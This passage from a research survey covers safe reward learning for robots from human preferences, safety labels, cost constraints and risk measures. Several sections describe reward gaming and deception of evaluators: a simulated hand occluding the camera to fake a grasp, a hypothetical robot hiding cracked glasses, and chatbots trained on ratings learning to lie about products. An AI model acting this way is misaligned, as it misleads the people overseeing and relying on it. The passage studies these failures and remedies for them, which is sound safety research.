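Kazantzidis and colleagues tested whether their simulated racing car drives more safely when evaluators also give the reason for a preference. Driving on the grass or the kerb counted as unsafe. They trained a world model on 600 recorded drives. One person then drove in this model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, and answered 500 questions about pairs of short clips from these episodes. The method, DROPJ, has not yet been tried on a physical robot.

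For each pair, the person stated whether each clip was safe. Only if both were safe did the program ask which was better. The answers determined a label, which is the probability that the reward model should assign to clip A being better:

| Clip A | Clip B | Preferred clip | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | not asked | 1 |
| unsafe | safe | not asked | 0 |
| unsafe | unsafe | not asked | 0.5 |
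| safe | safe | A | 0.75 |
| safe | safe | B | 0.25 |
| safe | safe | equal | 0.5 |

The safety questions added less than a second per pair. All 500 answers took about 66 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for plain preferences.

Each trained model then drove ten times in the actual game. For the same amount of feedback time, plain preferences led to much higher scores than labels marking each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. But the preferences didn't clearly reduce driving on the grass, even though the person had preferred clips where the car stayed on the road. With the reasons added, the car slowed down before turns and stayed on the road.

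*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, reports that plain preferences with ties allowed led to an average score of 2,423 points, with 6.3% of steps on the grass. With the labels in the table, the score was about 13% lower, at 2,097 points, with 0.0% of steps on the grass. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02 for the grass and p = 0.006 for the score). Compared with plain preferences without ties, the improvement on the grass was also significant, but the drop in score was not.

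The lost points are a poor measure of safety. The game awards 10 points for each new piece of track and subtracts only 1 for a step on the grass, so cutting corners barely lowers the score. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to this score reached about 2,800 points after taking roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training, and it still drove on the grass after training. The same problem can arise without human feedback whenever one number combines progress and danger.

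In the table, two unsafe clips get the label 0.5, the same as two equally good safe ones, so the label again doesn't show that both are unacceptable. It also doesn't show which clip is worse if one car brushes the kerb and the other spins off into the grass.

The result also depends on the exact weights. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried 16 combinations. When ordinary preferences had a weight of 1 and safety 0.75, the car spent 79% of its steps on the grass. When both had a weight of 0.75, it still spent 19% there, although the balance between safety and progress was the same as in plain preferences, where both weights are 1. A likely explanation is that a label of 0.75 sets the same target gap in reward whether the better car gained a metre or a whole bend, while a label of 1 doesn't. Engineers will therefore have to test the weights for each new robot, and on hardware each bad combination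 could cause harm.

### What the theorem proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues back their method with a theorem. It states that reward models trained with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The proof looks at how strongly each answer changes the reward model during fitting. The strength of this push is

$$|p - \mu|,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that clip A is better and $\mu$ is the label. An untrained reward model predicts about 0.5 for every pair. A safety answer with the label 1 then pushes with a strength of 0.5, and an ordinary preference with the label 0.75 pushes with 0.25. The reward model is thus under twice as much pressure to get the safety answer right.

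This holds only while the predictions are uncertain. Once the reward model predicts a safety answer with a probability of 0.95, that answer pushes with 0.05, while an ordinary preference predicted with a probability of 0.5 pushes with 0.25, five times as hard. The number of answers also matters. In the racing game, about three quarters of the usable pairs contained unsafe driving, because the person had driven onto the grass on purpose. If only 5 of 500 pairs showed anything unsafe, the safety answers would start with a combined push of 2.5, against about 124 from the ordinary ones. Where the two conflict, for instance over speed, the reward model could easily end up favoring progress over safety.

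More importantly, the theorem is about fitting a reward model and doesn't limit what the car does. The car plans in its world model, much like the ReQueST agent, and compares only 15 sequences of actions at a time. If all 15 lead onto the grass, the planner still picks one of them. It may also pick a sequence with a short unsafe stretch if the progress before and after it brings enough reward. The ten clean drives are therefore an experimental result, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an eleventh would be clean.

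### Several dangers at once

A harder version of the game had potholes that slowed the car down, and another added other cars it could hit as well. The person now named the most serious reason for each preference, and only that reason set the label. The harder versions needed more answers, 1,000 with potholes and 1,500 with potholes and cars, and each answer took about nine seconds.

With potholes only, a weight of 0.75 for ordinary preferences and 1 for both dangers again made the car safer than equal weights did. It also scored higher, since the equally weighted car often got stuck in potholes. Small changes then shifted the balance between the dangers. When the weight for potholes dropped to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the weight for grass dropped to 0.95, the car avoided nearly all the potholes but drove onto the grass to stay clear of them. A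 change of 0.05 can matter this much because, under the formula, training with a label of 0.95 stops pushing the scores apart once they differ by about 2.9, while training with a label of 1 keeps pushing them apart.

Once there were other cars, a lower weight for ordinary preferences no longer clearly helped. The car had fewer collisions but spent more time on the grass and in potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the ordinary preferences had contained safety information. The person had marked down clips that ended with the car heading for an obstacle. Nothing unsafe had happened yet, so these answers counted as ordinary preferences, and the lower weight reduced the effect of the person's foresight. A preference based on the kitchen glass that overhangs the shelf would also count for less, because the glass hasn't fallen. An evaluator who expects it to fall should be able to give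 "unsafe" as the reason before it does.

The dangers also affected each other. When the weight for collisions fell slightly, to 0.98, the car hit other cars more often, and it also ended up in more potholes because the collisions pushed it into them. Many of a household robot's dangers are connected in this way. If it is less careful about spilling water, for example, people will slip more often. Setting a separate weight for each danger therefore doesn't really let an engineer control each one separately.

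### When evaluators make mistakes or disagree

Safety reasons protect against some errors. Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars had stayed on the road. The models trained on plain preferences became much worse, while DROPJ lost some points but still kept almost entirely off the grass. When the errors were about unsafe clips, DROPJ coped to some extent with error rates of up to 10%, but all the methods broke down beyond 15%.

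A second person answered the same 600 questions. When both people gave an answer, they disagreed on only 2% of the pairs with unsafe driving and on 23% of the others. The car trained on the second person's answers scored about as well and also stayed off the grass. This is encouraging, but the 2% leaves out the hardest cases. Both people skipped 172 of the pairs and one of them skipped another 38, more than a third in total, because either the world model had produced nonsense or the situation was ambiguous. Skipping is reasonable when an image makes no sense, but a car that veers toward the grass and recovers just in time is the kind of borderline behaviour that a safety rule has to cover.

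The second person also treated driving close to the edge as mostly safe, and the resulting car approached the edge slightly more often. A robot that works near people would likewise learn its evaluators' idea of a safe distance, which may not suit the person standing next to it, who had no part in the evaluation.

### A separate limit on danger

A limit removes the trade between contacts and finished tasks. In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

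$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each moment, $c_t$ is the cost, meaning the danger, and $d$ is the highest average cost per episode that the engineer accepts. If $d$ allows one contact in 100 tasks, the hasty policy with its 14 contacts is out of the question, however many tasks it finishes. The usual way to solve this is with a self-adjusting weight on the cost, as in SafeDojo. An engineer can also discuss "one contact in 100 tasks" with the people affected, which is hardly possible with a label weight of 0.98.

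The cost signal can be programmed, like the collision signal behind SafeDojo or the damage scores in OopsieVerse. Programmed costs are consistent, and OopsieVerse's can also express severity. But they cover only the dangers that a programmer thought of, and a real kitchen has no sensor for the force on a child's fingers.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed learning a cost model from evaluators' labels instead. In this method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, the engineer supplies the reward, such as one for a short travel time, and the evaluator judges only danger. The evaluator watches an episode in segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm fits a cost model to these labels, improves the policy under the cost limit, and collects new episodes.

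A label for a long segment doesn't state which moment was unsafe. One could calculate the probability that a segment is safe by multiplying the probabilities for all its moments, but over 500 moments this product shrinks to almost nothing. Even if each moment is safe with a probability of 0.99, the result is only 0.007, and the fitting becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give each moment the label of its whole segment. With enough data, the estimated probability that a situation is safe becomes

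$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where the two numbers count how often the situation appeared in safe and in unsafe segments. Below one half, the cost model treats the situation as unsafe. Suppose the kitchen robot opens a drawer in 10 safe segments and in 30 segments in which it later pinches someone's hand. The estimate for opening the drawer is 0.25, so the robot will avoid drawers altogether.

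This error is on the cautious side. If the evaluator never misses a danger, an unsafe situation appears only in segments labelled unsafe, so the cost model always marks it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that the estimated cost is then never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within the cost limit in the model also does so in reality. The formula still works if evaluators occasionally miss a danger, as long as they label most segments containing it unsafe. It fails if they usually miss a danger, such as excessive grip force, because the clip doesn't show it. The proof also assumes that every situation that can occur appears in a segment the evaluator has rated. For a situation that appears in none, the formula is zero divided by zero.

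Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 standard tasks and three driving scenarios, all in simulation. No people took part. A script that knew the true costs gave all the labels. Some of the results, compared with an algorithm that had direct access to the true costs, were:

| Task | Danger | True costs known | Costs learned from labels | Episodes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | leaving the permitted area | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps | 890, one label each |
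| HalfCheetah | moving too fast | 0.42% of steps | 0.06% of steps | 4,113, one label each |
| Point Goal | obstacles (limit 40) | 34.2 | 35.1 | 7,892, a label for every step |
| Car Goal | obstacles (limit 40) | 41.7 | 41.3 | 3,867, a label for every step |

The learned costs worked nearly as well as the true ones, and in 7 of the 11 tasks the policy also reached about 80% of the reward. But the last column shows how much labeling this would require of people. In the obstacle tasks, which are the most similar to a robot moving among people, contacts were so brief that labels for whole episodes were useless, and the script had to label every step. Point Goal took about 7.9 million labels. Even at 500 frames a minute, a person would need more than 260 hours to label that many for one simple simulated robot.

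### Choosing what to ask

Chirra and colleagues reduced the number of questions put to the evaluator. Their system shows the evaluator an episode only if it contains enough situations unlike those already labelled. It converts sensor readings into short codes of plus and minus signs, so that similar readings share a code, and looks for codes that have not come up before. Questions become rarer as the policy stabilises. On a test task, this method gave better results with about 1,950 episodes than random selection did with 2,000. It also beat selecting the episodes where the cost model was least certain.

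The cost model was less accurate on new episodes, so new readings are a sensible place to look for mistakes. But they don't reliably indicate danger. A changed lamp may alter many readings, while a child's hand at the edge of the cupboard alters only a few. Also, the system can choose only from episodes the policy has already produced.

This matters because the policy's behavior affects which of the cost model's mistakes get corrected. If the model underestimates a danger, the policy runs into it, the evaluator marks the episode as unsafe, and the estimate improves. But the policy avoids situations whose danger the model overestimates, so those mistakes may never be corrected. Chirra and colleagues suspected this was why a system that kept only recent labels became too cautious. On a physical robot, correcting an underestimate this way means having the accident first. To avoid that, the evaluator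 would have to label behavior simulated by a world model, as in ReQueST.

Engineers can also reuse a separate cost model. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with a simple rolling robot, then used it without new labels to train a four-legged robot. In one task, the four-legged robot broke the safety rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained with the true costs, but it also got less done. The researchers had left the robot's own movements out of the cost model so that it would transfer. Leaving them out would be dangerous for a heavy machine, because its speed and mass determine how much harm a contact does.

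### Learning from recordings alone

A robot doesn't have to act during training if it can learn from existing recordings. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) asked people which of two recorded clips does the task better and, separately, whether each clip is safe. Their method, PreSa, adjusts the policy directly, without fitting a reward model or a cost model. The policy becomes more likely to act as in the preferred and safe clips and less likely to act as in the unsafe ones.

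To do this, the algorithm compares the new policy with a reference policy that imitates all the recordings. It scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to choose the actions in the clip. If the new policy makes each of ten actions 10% more likely, the clip's score is 10 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.95. Safe clips should score above the average clip and unsafe ones below it. The algorithm uses each clip's distance from the average to calculate a probability that the clip has its correct safety label. It then fits the task preferences as closely as it can while keeping the mean of these probabilities above a threshold.

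Gong and colleagues tested this with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People also judged drives by the finished policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on general preferences, in which people weighed progress and safety together. The lowest share, 63%, was for a version of Safe RLHF, a method for language models that fits separate reward and cost models and then maximises reward while keeping cost under a limit.

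PreSa's lead over general preferences seems to be about five drives in 60, so it could be chance. Still, it is consistent with the racing game result that a separate question about safety helps more than another preference. The poor result for Safe RLHF suggests that the question matters more than whether a cost model processes the answers. Gong and colleagues attribute that poor result to errors in the two learned models, which add up over a long sequence of actions, whereas a language model gives a single answer. People still judged about one in seven of PreSa's drives to be unsafe.

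The researchers tested many more tasks with simulated feedback, using 10,000 pairs of clips for each. Of the 17 tasks with individually listed results, PreSa's policy exceeded the cost limit in three and the Safe RLHF version in twelve. A clip counted as safe if its cost stayed within its share of the limit for a whole episode. With a limit of 40 collisions in 1,000 steps, a 100-step clip could contain four collisions and still count as safe, though a person watching it would probably not call it safe.

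Gong and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the average safety score on the labelled clips and the score on new ones. Part of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled clips and $\tau$ is the probability that the bound fails. For 20,000 clips and a $\tau$ of 5%, this comes to about 0.01, and a second part grows with the complexity of the policy. They conclude that a policy that is safe on the recordings will very probably remain safe in use. The bound doesn't support this conclusion. It applies to new clips from the same source as the recordings, while the finished robot produces its own behaviour. Besides, an uncertainty of one percentage point in an average is large when the harm in question happens once in 10,000 tasks.

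### Why an average can hide severe harm

PreSa's threshold applies to the mean probability of the correct label over all clips. If that probability is 0.99 for nine clips and 0.60 for a tenth, which may be the only one that shows a person's hand in the drawer, the mean is 0.951 and satisfies a threshold of 0.95.

Limits on average cost have the same weakness. Suppose one robot bumps lightly into somebody in one task out of ten, and each bump is assigned a cost of 1. Another robot never bumps into anyone, but once in 10,000 tasks it crushes a hand, which is assigned a cost of 1,000. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per task, so they satisfy the same limit. If evaluators only label events as safe or unsafe, the crushed hand also gets a cost of 1. The second robot's average is then 0.0001, and it looks a thousand times safer than the first.

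A risk-sensitive objective gives more attention to the worst outcomes. One common choice is the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. For a cost $C$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

A safety limit can apply to the average harm score over the worst 1% of tasks. For the robot that bumps into people, these tasks all involve light bumps, so the average is 1. For the robot that crushes hands, the worst 100 tasks in 10,000 include one with a score of 1,000 and 99 with a score of 0, so the average is 10. A limit of 2 would allow the first robot and exclude the second, while a limit on the average over all tasks would treat them the same. SafeDojo similarly averages the worst steps within a single attempt, but many harmless attempts can still hide a rare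 disaster.

The calculation works only because the crushed hand has a cost of 1,000. With safe/unsafe labels, the robot that crushes hands gets a value of 0.01 and again appears to be the safer one. A risk-sensitive objective therefore needs evaluators to grade how bad an outcome would be, and neither preferences nor the safety labels in these experiments record that. The objective also uses less of the data. Only the worst ten of 1,000 trial tasks determine the value, and most likely none of the 1,000 would include a crushed hand. The value would then be zero, and the limit would do nothing to prevent that accident.

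## What can evaluators see and predict from what they are shown?

Setting a limit on the worst outcomes requires evaluators to grade how bad an outcome would be, and they can grade only what they see or expect. If the robot's elbow blocks the camera's view of a hand being crushed in a drawer, evaluators won't give that injury a severity score of 1,000.

An early case comes from the researchers who developed the training loop. In 2017, Christiano's co-author Amodei and his colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object from human feedback. The hand moved between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object, and evaluators rewarded it. This required no intent to deceive, because a fake grasp scored as well as a real one. A second camera at the side would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the object, but a kitchen has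 many more places that no camera covers.

### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mention this hand and work out mathematically what training does with such feedback. In their model, the policy knows the complete state of the world, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a video. The evaluator forms a belief about what really happened and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. (The return is the total reward of a course of events.)

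Write $G$ for the true return and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the return that the evaluator expects after watching. The usual fitting procedure assumes that evaluators see everything, so the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and the algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. The evaluator can err in two directions:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

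$E^{+}$ is the overestimation and $E^{-}$ the underestimation. Lang and colleagues use their averages to define two failures of a policy relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy looks better to the evaluator than the reference policy does, and the average overestimation is higher.
- **Overjustification**: the policy is truly worse than the reference policy, and the average underestimation is lower. The robot pays a price to make a good impression.

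Suppose the kitchen robot puts glasses into the cupboard, and the evaluator sees only their front. An intact glass earns 10 points and a cracked one loses 10. Placing a glass slowly never cracks it but loses 3 points for the extra time. Placing glasses fast loses no points for time but cracks half of them, and the robot can turn the cracks towards the wall. A trusting evaluator is sure that slow placement is safe and believes that fast placement cracks 5% of the glasses. A suspicious evaluator believes that slow placement cracks 30% and fast placement cracks half. With the suspicious evaluator, the robot can also hold each glass up to the camera and turn it round, which loses another 4 points.

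| Evaluator | What the robot does | True return | Evaluator's estimate | Average $E^{+}$ | Average $E^{-}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusting | places slowly | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| trusting | places fast, hides cracks | 0 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| suspicious | places slowly | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| suspicious | places slowly, shows each glass | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Placing the glasses slowly is best in both cases, but training will not teach the robot to do so. With the trusting evaluator, the robot learns to hide cracks, which is deceptive inflation. With the suspicious one, it learns to show off every glass, which is overjustification. This extra handling takes time and gives the robot more chances to drop something. The robot benefits from hiding cracks as long as the trusting evaluator believes that fewer than 15% of the quickly placed glasses are cracked. The true share is 50%, but the evaluator need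 not be especially naive to make this mistake.

Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy isn't optimal according to the reward model. The proof assumes that the same course of events always produces the same observations, that evaluators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the returns they expect, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy that is optimal according to the reward model.

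When a trained policy looks better to evaluators than the truly optimal policy but is worse, they must overestimate it more or underestimate it less, on average. This is because a policy's average estimated return minus its average true return equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation, and that difference is larger for the trained policy. The same reasoning applies to any two policies when one looks better and is worse, so it also covers imperfectly trained robots with limited sensors. However, the theorem only classifies the failure and can't be used to predict how often training will produce a policy that looks good and is bad. That depends on what the evaluators can't see and what they assume about it.

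An engineer can also intervene by correcting the evaluators' assumptions. Lang and colleagues point out that the failures would disappear if evaluators knew exactly which policy they were watching and reasoned perfectly about its effects. They call this unrealistic, but a partial version is practical for a robot. After a trial, someone can take 20 glasses out of the cupboard and tell the evaluators that ten are cracked. Their estimate for fast placement then falls from 9 to 0, and the robot no longer benefits from hiding the cracks.

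### What more answers cannot settle

Lang and colleagues tested whether telling the algorithm what evaluators believe when they see a given video could correct for the blind spot. They used small simulated examples in which a software assistant installs programs and can suppress error messages, with a program acting as the evaluator. In four test cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

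The fourth case failed because the answers didn't contain the necessary information. Suppose no camera ever shows a hairline crack, and evaluators always believe that 95% of the glasses are intact. Their preferences then reveal only the average value of a glass, which is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. A reward of 9 for every glass, cracked or not, would produce the same answers, so more comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards. A robot trained on the second reward gets no extra reward for avoiding cracks.

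Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap evaluations based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full information. This suits robots well. For example, evaluators can't see torque in a video, but a display beside the video could show the force on the gripper. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what they can't see, though nobody yet knows how to make sure the answers are accurate.

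### Dangers that depend on what came before

A clip can also show everything in the room without showing why an action is dangerous. Wiping an electric fan is harmless unless the towel has just come out of the sink and the fan is running. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) counted such cases for simulated household agents. Each agent was a vision-language model that chose steps for a simulator to carry out, such as opening the fridge or wiping a plate. Written rules flagged unsafe steps and final states, and another model traced each problem to the step that caused it. The researchers then reset the simulator to that step and let the agent choose again.

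This produced 743 pairs of an unsafe action and an alternative. In 390 of them (52%), an evaluator would need information from an earlier action or state to determine why the action was unsafe. A clip of one or two seconds, the length that Christiano and colleagues used, would rarely contain that information. Rules flagged something 853 times, and 585 of those flags came only after the agent had finished, because it had left behind a hazard such as a running tap. An evaluator who watched only the middle of these episodes would have found nothing wrong.

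No people judged these hazards, so the figures indicate how much information a judgement needs, not how often evaluators get it wrong. The rules also covered only dangers that somebody had already thought of. A household robot could create others that take even more context to recognise, such as a cleaning product that is dangerous only because of what the robot poured into the same bucket earlier.

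Longer clips would supply the context, but they also make it harder to tell which step was responsible. The researchers compared two ways of training on preferences. When the preferred and rejected recordings came from separate attempts at a task, the agent completed none of 32 test tasks safely. When the two actions started from the same situation, it completed nine safely (28%), up from one (3%) before training. The size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 32 tasks, and the researchers also used them to select the best version of each agent. Still, it makes sense to show evaluators the history once and then let them compare two ways of continuing. In a simulator, this only requires a reset, but in a real kitchen nobody can restore exactly the same starting position after water has spilled.

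### Mistakes in plain view

Evaluators can also miss errors that are clearly visible. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle into a bin. In one video, the arm moved smoothly but threw away a bottle-shaped reusable thermos instead. 42% of participants judged this a success, although they knew the task and had seen a photo of the table beforehand.

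An evaluator with this impression would prefer the clip with the wrong bottle to one in which the arm fumbles with the correct one. The mix-up would be more serious if the robot confused water with drain cleaner. A written checklist ("Which object did the robot pick up?") might catch such errors by directing attention to the object, but the experiment didn't test one.

Dangers are even harder to notice when they are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The percentages don't transfer to robot evaluation, because the participants were searching still pictures, not watching a robot. But if the effect does transfer, evaluators will become less reliable as the robot improves,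 because dangerous clips will become rarer among the ones they watch. Imagined clips of dangerous behaviour, like those ReQueST searches for, would keep the share of dangers high during training, but they would not help someone who supervises the finished robot through many uneventful days.

### Predictions that the system can influence

If the harm comes after the clip ends, the evaluator has to predict it, and the system under evaluation may influence the prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advise customers. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot claims that one does, the customer is pleased and gives a good rating. The customer is disappointed only after the rating has gone into the training data.

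Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Let $s$ be the state of the world after it, $z$ the customer's state of mind, and $U(s, z)$ the benefit that the customer can expect from then on, given what they will decide to do. The two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s, z)\big].$$

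The foresight value averages over $b$, the customer's beliefs about the world, which depend on $z$ and therefore on what the chatbot has said. The hindsight value averages over $P^W$, the predictions of a world model that has not been part of the conversation. With the hindsight value, what the chatbot says can still change the customer's decision, but not the estimate of what that decision will lead to.

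The scoring rule illustrates the difference. A purchase that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1. If the chatbot lies about the television, the customer may expect a score of 1 but will get −1. If it tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the expected and actual scores are both 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the lie by 1 to 0, while training on hindsight favours the truth by 0 to −1. Training on foresight can teach the chatbot to lie without any plan to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces answers with better ratings and customers give better ratings to unfounded optimism.

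Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), goes like this:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A world model simulates the outcome, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The evaluator learns the outcome and only then rates the conversation.
4. The usual training on preferences follows.

### What happened when evaluators learned the outcome

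Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A large language model simulated the customer and the evaluator, served as the world model, and produced 11,000 preferences for each setting. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised the simulated customers' satisfaction while the actual benefit to them fell below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both.

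The researchers then gave the finished chatbots to 200 people. Each person had a shopping list with a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products' hidden features, and decided whether to buy something. They rated the chatbot immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
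|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so no evaluator could have identified the harmful one from these ratings, even though it left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a poor guide to consequences. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model gave all the training feedback and people only tested the results. The study covered only chatbots, and none of the outcomes involved physical harm.

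### Can simulated outcomes make robots safer?

The way a robot arm moves influences what evaluators expect to happen next. If it sets a glass down smoothly and withdraws without pausing, an evaluator may assume that the glass is stable, even when a third of its base is over the edge of the shelf. Simulated hindsight could correct this by extending the clip to show the glass falling when somebody slams the cupboard door.

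The argument from RLHS only partly applies to robots. Liang and colleagues could keep the chatbot's influence out of the world model by leaving the conversation out of its input, but a robot's actions must stay in the input because the outcome depends on them. At best, an engineer can start the simulation from the measured positions and condition of the objects instead of from the camera image the evaluator sees. If the world model works from that same image, it also misses a crack on the far side of the glass, and the simulated future will show an intact glass. The robot that hides cracks would then get good ratings in hindsight too.

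Simulated outcomes remove the incentive to mislead evaluators, as long as the robot can't influence the simulator's mistakes. But they don't make the simulated physics right. Take a glass with a base 6 cm wide and 2 cm of it over the edge. Its centre is 1 cm inside the edge, so a jolt that moves the glass more than 1 cm outwards will tip it off. If the slam starts it sliding at 0.3 metres per second, the glass slides a distance of

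$$x = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the gravitational acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. On a shelf with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it slides 1.15 cm and falls. A simulator that assumes 0.6 predicts 0.77 cm, and the glass stays up. The evaluator then sees a future in which nothing happens and may approve a placement that they would have marked down on their own judgement.

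Training can make such errors worse. In the chatbot experiments, the world model's mistakes didn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot couldn't learn to exploit them. But a robot's actions determine which part of the simulator produces the outcome. If the simulator overestimates friction, careless placements look safe and save time, so the algorithm will favour them. Cabi and colleagues saw their robot arm's early policies exploit a reward model's errors in the same way.

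Someone also has to choose which simulated future to show evaluators. If the door slams hard on five evenings out of 100, an evaluator who sees one evening picked at random has a 95% chance of seeing the glass stay where it is. The worst of 100 simulated evenings would almost certainly include a slam, but only if the simulator includes slamming doors. Liang and colleagues note that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For a robot, simulated hindsight is therefore most useful for dangers that engineers already know how to simulate and that evaluators tend to underestimate. Evaluators should probably also record what they expect before they see the simulated outcome. If they expect a fall and the simulator shows none, that is a reason to check the glass, the shelf or the physics.

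### How well do people predict robots?

If simulators can't take over the whole job, it matters how well people can predict what a robot will do. In several studies, people predicted a robot's path or whether it would succeed. None of these studies had them predict whether the robot was about to hurt someone.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots behave in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and avoid squares that carried a penalty. The other could take a detour to pick up a skateboard, which reduced the penalty for each later step. Participants watched example routes, practised with feedback and then drew the route that the robot would take on a new map. Some also explained their reasoning, and others corrected wrong routes. The results did not support any of the six hypotheses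 about the benefits of these exercises. With 12 to 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

People were much better at predicting the taxi than the skateboarder. Narayan attributes this to the skateboarder's closer trade-offs, where a slightly longer detour changes the best route. A robot that weighs speed against distance from a person constantly makes close trade-offs, so an evaluator who has watched it pass people safely in several rooms may still mispredict its route in the next room.

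Robots can also make themselves easier to predict. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls a plan *t*-predictable if an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions can infer the rest. In the planner's model, observers expect low-cost plans and give a plan with cost $c$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta c}$, where $\beta$ expresses how efficient they expect the robot to be. If $\beta$ is 1 and two ways of finishing differ in cost by 0.1, the observer gives the lower-cost one a probability of 52%. If they differ by 3, it is 95%. The planner therefore chooses first actions that leave only one low-cost way to finish, even if the whole route gets longer.

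In an online experiment, 200 participants (after exclusions) predicted the order in which a simulated robot would visit several targets. They did significantly better when the robot planned its route this way, and the model's predicted success rates correlated strongly with the actual ones ($r = 0.87$). The same idea could help a person decide early whether to stop a robot. But the observers knew the goal, the robot pursued it competently, and nothing unexpected happened. Any of these conditions may fail to hold with a dangerous robot. For example, if the robot has misunderstood the instruction, an observer who assumes it is pursuing the correct goal will confidently predict the wrong actions.

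### Reading success rates

People who haven't watched a robot often have to rely on its test results. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, gave 112 non-experts real data on 16 household tasks performed by robot arms, and kept the answers of 101. Before each video, participants saw some combination of an estimated success rate, a likely failure, and the success rate and a typical failure from a similar task, then said how confident they were that the robot would succeed.

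Only the estimated success rate for the task itself made predictions significantly more accurate, and even with it people were right 61.9% of the time. The robots had an average success rate of about 66%, and the researchers chose the videos to match each task's rate, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better than the participants. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers inferred yes-or-no predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. But participants also seemed overconfident. When they were most certain of success, the displayed success rate averaged about 76%, so roughly one attempt in four would fail.

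For safety, the type of failure matters more than the rate. A robot that drops a vase in 5% of attempts can do more damage than one that fails to pick it up in 50%. Participants seemed to understand this. Most found descriptions of failures useful, and one of the 14 people in a follow-up next to a real robot wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone". The researchers recommend that developers report both common and worst-case failures, which would at least alert evaluators to known dangers. They also caution that their results may not apply to safety-critical tasks.

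### Which failures lower people's confidence

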